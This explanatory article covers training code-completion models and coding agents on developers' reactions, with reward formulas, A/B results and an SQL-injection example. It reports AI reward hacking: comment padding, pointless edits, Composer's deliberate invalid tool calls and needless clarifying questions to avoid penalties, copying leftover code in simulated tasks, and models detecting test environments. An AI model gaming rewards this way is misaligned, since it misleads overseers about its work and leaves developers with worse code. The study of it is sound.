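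The attempt rate is the share of opportunities at which the tool tries to make a suggestion, and the feedback rate is the share of attempts that reach the developer. Suppose a tool attempts 80% of opportunities and shows 40% of the results, and developers accept 25% of the suggestions they see. If each accepted suggestion has five tokens of four characters, the tool scores 1.6 accepted characters per opportunity. Codeium reported a score of 1.27 for its own tool.

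Nick claims that characters per opportunity "cannot be gamed", and it does defeat several ways of inflating the acceptance rate. Matt, in *Why You Should Not Trust All the Numbers You See*, points out that Codeium could approach 100% acceptance by suggesting only semicolons at the ends of lines in Java. Characters per opportunity would then collapse. Cutting each suggestion in half wouldn't help either, because the developer would still accept the same number of characters. The measure also guided a decision at Codeium, when a larger model raised the acceptance rate by several points but was so slow that many suggestions arrived too late. Characters per opportunity fell until engineers made the model faster.

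However, this formula doesn't penalize rejected suggestions. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions over 1,000 opportunities, and developers accept 30 of them at 40 characters each, for a score of 1.2. If the tool then shows another 400 and developers accept only eight, the score rises to about 1.5, despite 392 more useless interruptions. Nick acknowledges that a small loss in characters per opportunity is probably worth a large gain in acceptance rate, because developers enjoy accepting suggestions. Codeium therefore didn't rely on the measure alone.

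Padding can also raise the score if developers accept padded completions as readily as shorter ones, because the formula counts characters at acceptance, before the developer edits or deletes anything. An early version of GitHub's completion model learned through reinforcement learning to write longer completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* later promoted a different measure for Windsurf, the share of committed code that came from the assistant, and described it as hard to game. The measure excludes code that developers delete before committing, but a pointless comment still raises the score if nobody removes it.

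## Training completion models on accepted and rejected suggestions

A display filter leaves the completion model unchanged. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues at Cursor described training Tab, the company's completion and next-edit model, on developers' reactions so that it would produce fewer unwanted suggestions. They preferred this to a separate filter because it reused what Tab had already learned about code.

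### Cursor's training cycle

Cursor's Tab model runs every time a developer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. To train it, Cursor sends users a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and logs which suggestions they accept. It converts these responses into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Cursor then sends out the adjusted model as the next checkpoint and repeats the process with users' responses to it.

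Deploying a checkpoint and collecting users' reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time on average, but it shows a suggestion only when its confidence is high enough. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other vendors train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples, and release a new model every few months.

Cursor published a simplified version of its reward. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the developer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. For any threshold t, the three rewards are 1 − t, −t and 0. If the developer accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

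p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − pt − t + pt = p − t.

The average reward is positive when p, the chance of acceptance, is above t. With t at 0.25, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximizes the reward therefore shows the first and withholds the second. To do this, Tab presumably learns something close to an estimate of p.

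Over many requests, the total reward equals the number of accepted suggestions minus t times the number shown. If t is 0.25 and developers accept 300 of 1,000 suggestions, the model scores 300 − 250, or 50. If it shows only ten and developers accept nine, its acceptance rate rises from 30% to 90%, but its score falls to 6.5. A company that rewarded the acceptance rate instead would push its model towards showing almost no suggestions.

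The simplified reward is flawed because it counts all accepted suggestions equally. A closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance earns 0.70 on average, while a ten-line function with a 35% chance earns 0.10, so the reward favors the bracket. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code and showing more suggestions. The company has not published that formula or the threshold it uses.

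### The policy gradient

Training has to work out how to change each weight so that the average reward rises. This is awkward because the reward depends on a person, and no equation connects a weight in the model to a developer's decision to press Tab. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which needs only the model's own probabilities and a record of the rewards. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, used the same kind of method at Microsoft. For a single suggestion, their formula comes down to

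∇J(θ) = E[(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | the model's weights |
| x | the context, such as the code around the cursor and recent edits |
| y | the model's output, which may be a suggestion or nothing |
| π(y \| x) | the probability that the model, with its current weights, produces y in context x; this is the "policy" |
| R | the reward for that output |
| b | a baseline, roughly the reward to expect in this context |
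| J(θ) | the average reward |
| ∇ | the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases |
| E | the average over contexts and over outputs drawn from the current model |

The formula comes from taking the gradient of the average reward. In a given context, the average reward is the sum of π(y | x) × R over all possible outputs. Changing the weights changes only the probabilities, so the gradient is the sum of ∇π(y | x) × R. There are too many possible outputs to add up, but ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over outputs that the model produces. The training software calculates ∇ log π from the model and reads R from the logged data. Each update makes an output more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if below.

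Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. Gong and colleagues had their model attempt each task eight times during training and calculated the baseline from the rewards of those attempts. If half of them pass and the baseline is a plain average, a pass counts as +0.5 and a failure as −0.5. If all eight pass, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so the team left out tasks that were too easy or too hard. This way of setting the baseline doesn't work with live users, because they react to only one suggestion at a time.

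The data must be on-policy because E is an average over the current model's outputs. Suppose that in one context the model can write suggestion A, which developers accept 30% of the time, or B, which they accept 55% of the time. With a threshold of 25%, the average reward is 0.05 for A and 0.30 for B, so training should move the model towards B. An old checkpoint wrote A nine times out of ten, while the current one writes each half the time. If Cursor applied the formula to the old logs, A would contribute 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and B only 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030, and the update would push the model back towards A.

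Giving the old records of B more weight can correct for this, but it also magnifies the noise in those records, which may be few. Weighting also can't provide reactions to a suggestion that the old model never made. Cursor solves this by deploying each new checkpoint and collecting fresh reactions, so the training speed depends on how quickly it can put new models in front of users.

### What changed in Tab

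The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, assuming the same number of requests. Cursor did not publish the acceptance rate itself. If it had been 25% before, the figures for 1,000 old suggestions would be:

| | Old model | New model |
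|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 250 | 253 |
| Rejected | 750 | 537 |
| Total simplified reward, t = 0.25 | 0 | about 55 |

Nearly all the gain in this example comes from the 213 rejected suggestions that developers no longer see. But Tab's training probably also led it to write some suggestions that developers liked better, because hiding 21% of suggestions would raise the acceptance rate by only 27%, even if developers would have rejected every hidden one. The other possibility is that developers read the remaining suggestions more carefully. Cursor did not report how long the accepted suggestions were, how much of the code developers kept, or whether it worked.

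### GitHub adds retained characters

GitHub also began by optimizing for acceptance. *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) reported a 6% relative rise in acceptance rate as a main result of an updated Copilot model and called it a productivity gain. By October 2025, when GitHub introduced a custom completion model, it was also optimizing for accepted and retained characters because of concerns about short, simple suggestions.

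Gong and colleagues define this measure as the average number of characters per user that developers accept and have not reverted after either 30 seconds or 5 minutes. They cap each user's total at 35,000 characters so that a few heavy users can't dominate the average. Suppose one model's suggestions average 10 characters, and a developer accepts 40 out of 100 and keeps them all. Another model's suggestions average 60 characters, and she accepts 25 out of 100 and keeps four fifths of the accepted text. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, but the second leaves her with 1,200 characters instead of 400.

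In 2026, one of Microsoft's A/B tests showed a drop in retained code that counting acceptances alone would have missed. Gong and colleagues had trained a single model to replace Copilot's completion model and the model that handled nearby and distant edits. With the new model, the number of accepted suggestions per user was about the same as before (2.9% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% lower to 10.4% higher), but accepted and retained characters after 30 seconds fell by 13.3% (interval 5.8% to 20.7%).

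After an earlier test, the team suspected that developers were accepting a promising start and then rewriting it because the rest was missing. It added training examples with longer, complete suggestions and a second AI grader to fail incomplete ones, such as a function's first line without its body. The average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters, but several later candidate models still did worse on retained characters. When Microsoft tested the final model together with changes to how the editor requested and displayed suggestions, the loss in retained characters shrank to 3.3% and was no longer statistically significant.

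One of those display changes shows the opposite pattern. The editor can show the first part of a suggestion before the rest arrives. Turning this off, with the same model, reduced accepted suggestions by 10.2%. Retained characters fell by only 1.3%, which could easily be chance. Some of the acceptances a model is rewarded for may therefore result from how the editor displays suggestions.

The number of retained characters is also an imperfect measure, because it can rise if the assistant shows more or longer suggestions, even if developers delete the same share of the suggested text. GitHub reported 20% more accepted and retained characters for its 2025 model and took this to mean that more of each suggestion stayed in the final code. But the acceptance rate also rose by 12%. If the number of suggestions shown stayed the same, each accepted suggestion added only about 7% more retained characters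 on average (1.20 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.07), possibly because the suggestions were longer.

### How GitHub trained its completion model

GitHub trained the 2025 model in three stages. The first, mid-training, familiarized it with current languages and libraries. The second was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. GitHub used it to teach the model to fill in the middle, which means writing code that fits between the text before and after the cursor. General chat models were bad at this, inserting code in the wrong place, repeating what came before the cursor or overwriting what came after.

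In the last stage, GitHub used reinforcement learning with rewards and penalties based on three criteria:

| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Quality | code that compiles and follows the project's style, for example in its indentation and imports |
| Relevance | suggestions that stay on task and fit the surrounding code and the purpose of the file |
| Helpfulness | suggestions that save manual work and use up-to-date library functions |

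All of these should make acceptance more likely, but none is acceptance itself, and they don't guarantee that the code is correct. The faulty leap-year function compiles, fits its file and saves typing. When GitHub compared candidate models, it ran unit tests, which check whether code produces the expected results. But it listed success in builds and tests among the parts of the reward it still planned to refine.

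GitHub attributes the long, over-commented completions of an early version to reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend. The company didn't explain which part of the reward had favoured length. Comments are an easy way to add it, because they can't stop the code from compiling and they usually concern the task at hand. A padded leap-year suggestion might look like this:

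```python
# Check whether the given year is a leap year
# A leap year is divisible by 4
# Return True if it is, and False otherwise
return year % 4 == 0
```

The comments make the suggestion four times as many lines without changing what it does, and here they also repeat the mistake.

Gong and colleagues had a similar problem with a different bonus. They wanted their model to propose several related edits at once, so they tried adding 0.1 to the reward for two edits and 0.2 for three or more, if an AI judge rated the response highly enough. They subtracted 0.1 for a single edit. The model learned to add pointless edits such as trivial comments. The team compared nine candidates trained with versions of this bonus and nine trained without it, using a benchmark in which an AI judge predicts developers' reactions. The median predicted acceptance rate was 30.7% with the bonus and 34.4% without.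 The comparison is only suggestive because the groups also differed in other ways, but the team dropped the bonus.

### Rewarding acceptance and selecting for it

Cursor uses acceptance during training, so every logged reaction can change the model's weights. GitHub trained its 2025 model on the three criteria, then used acceptance, retained characters and other measures in A/B tests to decide whether to release it. An A/B test can only choose among models that engineers have already trained, so it can't create one that writes flashy but useless code. Repeated updates on an acceptance reward, however, could gradually train a model to write such code.

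Microsoft A/B tested 24 candidates for the 2026 model. To be selected, a candidate had to achieve the intended improvement without a statistically significant loss on other measures, including accepted suggestions, dismissals and retained characters. Microsoft also rejected candidates that did well in the tests but put insertions in the wrong place or duplicated code when staff tried them. The best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the effects they report.

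Their work also blurs the line between the two approaches. Their model's reward came from an AI judge and a set of fixed checks, such as whether the code still compiles after an edit. To tune the judge, the team used recorded editing situations in which developers had accepted a suggestion, rejected one or received none. The judge rated these examples, and an AI agent studied where the ratings disagreed with the labels, then rewrote the judge's instructions. After 24 rounds, the judge failed 8.4% fewer of the good examples and passed 1.1% fewer of the bad ones.

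This judge lets old acceptances influence the reward for every new attempt, even though users never see most of those attempts. The judge can in principle fail a suggestion that a hurried developer would accept, which is an advantage over Cursor's simplified reward. However, the judge is tuned to agree with developers, so it may also learn some of their mistakes. The gains were measured on the same examples the agent used for the rewriting, so they don't show how well the judge predicts reactions to new code.

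### Other ways to learn from developers

A reward records whether the developer took the suggestion, but not what she wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent recovers this information. When the developer's editor requests a completion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code between them until the developer opens another file or changes the surrounding code. The system treats whatever is there at that point as the correct completion. A larger language model trims it to the next logical unit, and further checks remove broken code, passwords and personal data.

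Tencent fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion weights on 50,000 such examples. This method trains the model on the developer's correction if she fixes the leap-year line, but on the fault if she accepts the line and moves on. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a "quick hack" and want a better way to judge its quality.

To keep the model from specializing in trivial completions, they also removed many of the very short training examples, such as closing brackets, and added more of medium length. Over five months of improvements to the method, the acceptance rate among Tencent's own developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of code written by the assistant increased much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the model may have been making fewer or shorter suggestions. Dong and colleagues call these measures "un-gamifiable", but withholding unpopular suggestions is enough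 to raise the acceptance rate.

Augment Code, another maker of coding assistants, trained a separate reward model on developers' behaviour in the editor. Dong (2024), in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, says the company recorded sequences of text changes along with the state of the repository, then used reinforcement learning to train its completion model to score higher on the reward model. The data came from Augment's own staff and from users who had opted in, not from customers' proprietary code. Augment equates the improvement with doubling the size of the model, and also with ten times as much fine-tuning data in one part of the post and twice as much training data in another. The post does not give the reward or any acceptance rates.

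JetBrains trained its Mellum models with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. According to *Mellum* (2025), the main measures of the models' quality in production are the acceptance rate and the share of code written by completion. Measuring quality by acceptance doesn't mean the preferences used in training came from users.

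Researchers outside these companies have had to find substitutes for users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with open software. The team modified an editor plugin to report an acceptance when the user pressed Tab, and a rejection when the user made other edits or ten seconds passed. It didn't have enough users to train on, so it used a language model to score each completion from 0 to 10. The average score of a model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 4.5 to 6.9, higher than that of a related model with 32 billion. This shows that the training software works and that a small model can learn to score well with a particular judge. It is little evidence of how real developers would respond, especially as the team used the same kind of score for both training and testing.

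Most other published work rewards a completion for resembling code that a person wrote. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, completions are often fragments that can't run on their own, so executing them usually takes too many resources or provides too little information to be the main reward. For example, *NES* (2025) gives the highest reward for an exact match with the recorded edit, partial credit for a similar one and −1 for anything else. These rewards can penalize good code. If the developer wrote `calendar.isleap(year)`, a model that correctly writes out the leap-year rule may score badly, although she might have accepted either version. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) also adds a reward term for length because extra lines can otherwise earn undeserved reward.

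Vendors' disclosures show that developers' reactions now shape completion models, but usually lack the detail others would need to check how. Cursor's account omits the full reward function and any measure of whether developers kept the code they accepted. GitHub and Microsoft have published far more about their training, including failed experiments. But when GitHub announced that it would train on individual users' Copilot data from April 2026, it didn't specify whether accepted suggestions would serve as examples to imitate, rewards, or test cases for tuning a judge.

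## Training coding agents on users' reactions

A developer reacts to a completion within seconds, but a coding agent may read ten files, run the tests twice and edit three functions before she responds. A company that trains on her response has to infer whether she was satisfied and which of those steps led to her response. In March 2026, Cursor described training its agent model, Composer, on users' responses, using the same general method as for Tab.

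### Reading a reaction to a whole task

Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* explains how Cursor tests changes to its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Cursor measures two signals, persistent edits and dissatisfied follow-ups. It tracks the first with the "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes still in the codebase after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's reply to the agent's first output and judges whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as a strong sign of success, and pasting a stack trace (the error report from a crashed program) counts as a sign of failure. The training reward probably uses similar measures, but Cursor hasn't published it.

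Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a booking form reject impossible dates. The agent writes 40 lines, and an hour later 36 of them remain, for a Keep Rate of 90%. She may have removed the other four because they were wrong, or because she changed her mind about the form. Many sessions leave no edits to count. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real agent sessions, the most common aim was to understand existing code rather than write code, and the user's next message is the only signal in those sessions.

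In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back against the agent's output in nearly half of turns, so there are plenty of messages to read. But people also push back to steer an agent, so "use the other date library" may be a complaint or a new requirement.

Research on general chatbots suggests that users' dissatisfaction is hard to detect. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on English conversations in which users had reported whether they were dissatisfied. The best detector scored about 33%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. Cursor's judge may well do better, because a pasted stack trace is easier to interpret than mild disappointment, but the company hasn't published the judge's error rate.

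Feedback may be hard to learn from even when it is interpreted correctly. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether a chat model improved more when its training used the content of users' follow-up messages as well as whether users were pleased. Using the content helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones, which are closer to an agent's work.

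### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor calls its method real-time RL. As with Tab, the company converts users' reactions to the current checkpoint into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and deploys the result. Jackson and colleagues add that before each deployment, Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to check for significant regressions. The cycle uses billions of tokens of user interactions and takes about five hours. Cursor deploys the new checkpoints to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

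The test suites include CursorBench, a private benchmark based on the work of Cursor's own engineers. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company traces committed code back to the agent request that produced it, pairing a realistic request with a solution. These tests could block a checkpoint that pleases users but solves fewer problems, as long as the benchmark includes the kinds of problems the checkpoint has become worse at solving.

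The cycle is fast enough to keep the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is still noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions. They also warn that training on reactions to older checkpoints would make it easier to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps.

However, a short cycle leaves little time for problems to appear. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. By the time a user finds a bug a week later, Cursor could have deployed more than thirty newer checkpoints. Waiting a week for feedback would catch more bugs, but the feedback would be about a model that Cursor had long since replaced.

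### The A/B results

Cursor reports these changes from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The company doesn't report starting rates, numbers of users, confidence intervals or how many training cycles produced the changes. If the figures are relative changes from, for example, 80% of edits persisting and 10% of tasks drawing a dissatisfied reply, about 18 more edits in every 1,000 would now persist and about three fewer tasks in every 1,000 would draw such a reply.

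All three measures improved, which is better evidence than a gain in only one. Jain says Cursor looks for this kind of agreement across measures instead of optimizing a single one. But the three aren't independent, since users may complain less just because the agent answers sooner. They also don't measure whether the agent completed the task, whether the code was correct or secure, or how much work it caused later.

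### Two cases of reward hacking

Cursor found two ways Composer had learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, such as a badly formed one. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward.

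Discarding broken calls didn't reward them, but they still became more common, probably because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 100%. On hard tasks, valid attempts often failed and training made them less likely, so broken calls gained some of the probability that valid ones lost. On easy tasks, valid attempts usually succeeded and training made them more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

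In the second, subtler case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and code it didn't write couldn't be penalized. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of what it calls a "quirk" in the reward function, nothing discouraged Composer from asking more and more of them. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the share, but it hasn't published either version of the function.

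Tab's simplified reward gives zero for showing no suggestion, which works because the developer can keep typing. A developer who has handed a whole task to an agent still needs it done, so an agent that asks a needless question should earn less than zero.

Edit persistence can improve while this is happening. Suppose an agent makes 60 routine edits, of which 57 persist, and 40 risky ones, of which 20 persist. If it replaces half of the risky edits with questions that don't lead to edits, its persistence rate rises from 77% to 84%, but users end up with 67 lasting edits instead of 77. Cursor's A/B results don't include the number of edits, so the reported gain in persistence could partly reflect more cautious editing.

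### What real users can expose

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a greater risk in real-time RL, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects reactions and converts them into rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and are "less forgiving", so an attempted hack ends up revealing a flaw the company can fix.

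This is plausible for failures that users notice. If the agent reports fixing the booking form and the form still crashes, the developer will probably paste in the error or undo the edit. A simulated task might miss the crash if its tests never open the form. Jain gives a related reason for testing on live traffic: some output passes an automatic grader but feels worse to the developers using it.

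Cursor's two cases support the argument less well than they might seem to. Users almost certainly disliked the broken tool calls and needless questions, but the reward didn't reflect this. Cursor's engineers found the problem with the questions by watching how often the model edited code. A user's reaction can correct the model only if she notices the fault and responds to it, and the company's software interprets her response correctly.

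Users miss many faults in an agent's code, so their reactions don't reflect those faults. Suppose the agent writes a date check that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The developer tries a few dates from this year, sees the right results and asks for the next feature. Because she keeps the code and her next message contains no complaint, both signals count the edit as a success. An automatic test for 29 February 1900 would have caught the fault.

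Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", then raising it produces a better model by definition. That is true, but whether the reward captures what users want is the point in dispute. Users want correct dates as well as a form that appears to work, and the reward reflects only what they have noticed so far. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist.

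### Training on simulated tasks

Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated coding environments. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), each environment contains a codebase and the same kinds of tools as the real product. The model attempts each task several times, and the training procedure compares the attempts, which it can't do with live users.

The reward depends on whether the code is correct and concise and follows good engineering practice. Cursor adds rewards for style and communication, along with penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also penalizes long attempts according to the formula

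C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, going from 0 to 3 units of effort costs 2 points, but going from 96 to 99 costs only about 0.3. The agent therefore has a strong reason to finish easy tasks quickly and room to keep working on hard ones. Cursor can thus train for speed, one of the three gains in its A/B tests, without any reactions from users.

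Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, while Kimi K2.5, the open model that Cursor built it from, scored 36.0%. The gain came from further pretraining on code as well as RL, and it can't be compared directly with a 2.28% change in persistence, but it shows how much a company can improve an agent before any user reacts to it.

Models can also hack rewards in simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it did for Composer 2. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model being trained has to rebuild it so that the tests pass. Composer 2.5 sometimes recovered parts of the missing code from leftover files instead of working them out. Cursor discovered this with monitoring agents.

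*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, measured how much such cheating can distort a score. With added checks on task quality and the model's behaviour, the rate of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of a standard benchmark, while the rate of honest solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all tasks, the overall score fell from about 69% to 61% even though the model solved many more tasks honestly. This supports Cursor's point that test scores alone can reward cheating.

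Simulations are also imperfect copies of real use. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect when it is running in a fake environment. Users are even harder to imitate, and Jackson and colleagues prefer real reactions partly because simulated users introduce their own errors. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds a simulated user from a developer's recorded session and replays part of that session with other agents. Of 16 people who tried this with their own sessions, 15 agreed that they had learned something new about the agents. That makes the replays useful for choosing an agent, but doesn't show that the simulated users are accurate enough to supply a training reward.

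### Learning which step went wrong

An agent's attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single reward at the end barely distinguishes a bad decision from the good ones around it. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added hints at the point of the mistake. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a reminder listing the available tools and recalculates the model's probabilities for that turn. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the reminder.

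The user's own complaint can serve as the hint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) scores each token of the model's response by

log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎),

where x is the conversation so far, yᵢ is the token being scored, y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it, and o is the user's follow-up. Suppose an agent edits a test file and the developer replies, "Leave the tests alone." The model originally gave the token that began this edit a probability of 60%. With her reply in view, it gives that token 6%, for a score of about −2.3, so training makes the edit less likely. Tokens from harmless steps, such as opening the file, keep roughly the same probability and score near zero. This locates the mistake more precisely than one reward for the whole task, but the developer still has to notice it first.

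Other companies are learning from agent sessions too. *The Verification Horizon* calls users "the most faithful verifiers" and reports that training on their feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. In Tencent's *Echo*, Dong and colleagues propose that agents could learn from the final state of the user's work, but they tested this only on code completion.

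Cursor also uses reactions less directly. In a talk summarized in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor describes an outer loop, in which ratings, comments and A/B tests help the company choose what to test and which harder tasks to create. An inner loop then trains the model on those tasks. He expects the biggest speed-ups from the inner loop.

According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5*, the Cursor data used to train that model captured real interactions between developers and agents, so that the model could learn how agents work inside a codebase. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes fine-tuning the next model on examples generated by Grok 4.5, followed by RL on a wide range of agent tasks. Neither announcement mentions a reward based on live reactions, nor does Cursor's *Grok 4.7*. Cursor took the name Grok Build in November 2026, according to Bonifacic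 (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. It may still run the five-hour cycle, but it hasn't published results for these models.

Longer tasks would make such a cycle harder to run. Grok 4.7's training gave more weight to problems that take many hours, and a user who returns only at the end reacts once, when she might previously have reacted ten times. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but "crisper", because she judges a finished result instead of a single edit. She will also have more code to check at once, so she may check less of it.

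## Why acceptance can reward code that looks right but is wrong

A developer usually decides within seconds whether to accept a completion, so her decision can't account for flaws that take longer to notice. If she accepts a flawed suggestion as readily as a sound one, both get the same reward, and training doesn't make the flaw rarer. If she accepts the sound version less often because it is longer or slower to read, training makes the flaw more common.

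There is fairly good evidence that developers accept code before checking it properly. Training on their decisions could make hidden flaws more common or just fail to reduce them. Which of these happens depends on how developers react to flawed and correct versions of the same code, and researchers have hardly measured that.

### An unsafe query that earns more

Suppose a developer is building a website and needs to look up a user by name in a database. The assistant could write either of these lines:

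```python
# unsafe
cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")

# safe
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

Both lines find Ada when the name is `Ada`. The unsafe line puts whatever a visitor typed straight into the database command. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the command matches every user whose name is empty or for whom 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns the whole table. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after the language of the command. The safe line sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats anything the visitor types as a name.

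The unsafe line reads like the finished query, while the safe one requires the reader to match a placeholder to a value. Suppose developers therefore accept the unsafe line 40% of the time and the safe one 34% of the time (both figures are invented). Under Cursor's simplified reward, a suggestion's average reward is its chance of acceptance minus the threshold t. With t at 0.25, that is 0.15 for the unsafe line and 0.09 for the safe one. If the model writes each half the time, the baseline is their average, 0.12, so the unsafe line is 0.03 above it and the safe line 0.03 below. Each update makes the unsafe line a little more likely, and nothing in the reward stops its probability from rising toward 100%.

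Raising the threshold t lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the unsafe line still earns more than the safe one. It can also make the problem worse by discouraging safe code. At t = 0.35, the unsafe line still earns 0.05, but the safe line earns −0.01, which is less than the model would earn by showing nothing.

The unsafe line loses its lead if enough developers who would have accepted it notice the flaw and reject it. The table shows the results when some do, with t back at 0.25.

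| Would-be accepters who notice | Acceptance of the unsafe line | Its average reward | What earns the model most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.15 | the unsafe line |
| 10% | 36% | 0.11 | the unsafe line |
| 15% | 34% | 0.09 | a tie |
| 25% | 30% | 0.05 | the safe line |
| 40% | 24% | −0.01 | the safe line |

The order reverses only if more than 15% of them notice before pressing Tab. If the model can't write the safe line at all, showing the unsafe line beats showing nothing until 37.5% notice.

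### What developers check before they accept

*Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) observed 20 programmers, most of them academics, who used Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes while talking through what they were doing. Those who already knew what they wanted to write judged suggestions by what the paper calls "pattern matching", looking for the function and variable names they expected and for control structures such as loops. One immediately rejected a suggestion because it used a loop instead of recursion. Both database queries would pass this check, since they call the same function and mention the same table and column.

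Barke and colleagues connect this habit with older research in which programmers briefly saw a short piece of code and answered questions about it. They did best on control flow, the order in which steps run, and worse on data flow, where values come from and go. SQL injection is a data-flow problem because the unsafe line is dangerous if `name` can come from a stranger, and the code that determines this may be in another file.

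Programmers who didn't know how to proceed took more care, comparing several suggestions and often running the code. But one programmer who had never used a particular networking library became confident in a suggestion because Copilot's alternatives all called the same method. If a model has learned a common mistake, all of its suggestions may contain that mistake.

Some developers accept a suggestion before checking it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers did a short task with Copilot, then watched a recording of their session and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. In 61 cases they had put off thinking about a suggestion, and they accepted nearly all of these. If each case was a separate suggestion, that is about one in six of all the suggestions they accepted. Some accepted early to see the code with syntax colouring, and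 others to see the rest of a function that Copilot was proposing line by line.

| | Checked before accepting | Put off checking |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before accepting | 4.0 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Average time including checks after accepting | 7.0 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| Chance of editing the suggestion later | 18% | 53% |

When programmers put off checking a suggestion, they did most of the checking after accepting it, when the acceptance reward had already been recorded. They edited more than half of these suggestions, but the simplified reward would give each one the full 0.75. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that putting off checks inflates acceptance rates, and they recommend counting suggestions that are still in the code after some time, such as ten minutes. They didn't measure how many bugs the checks caught, and they note that the study leaves out long-term problems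 such as security flaws.

Both studies were small, and their participants did assigned tasks with the 2022 version of Copilot, which many had never tried. Developers have since had years of practice with assistants, which could have made them warier or more trusting.

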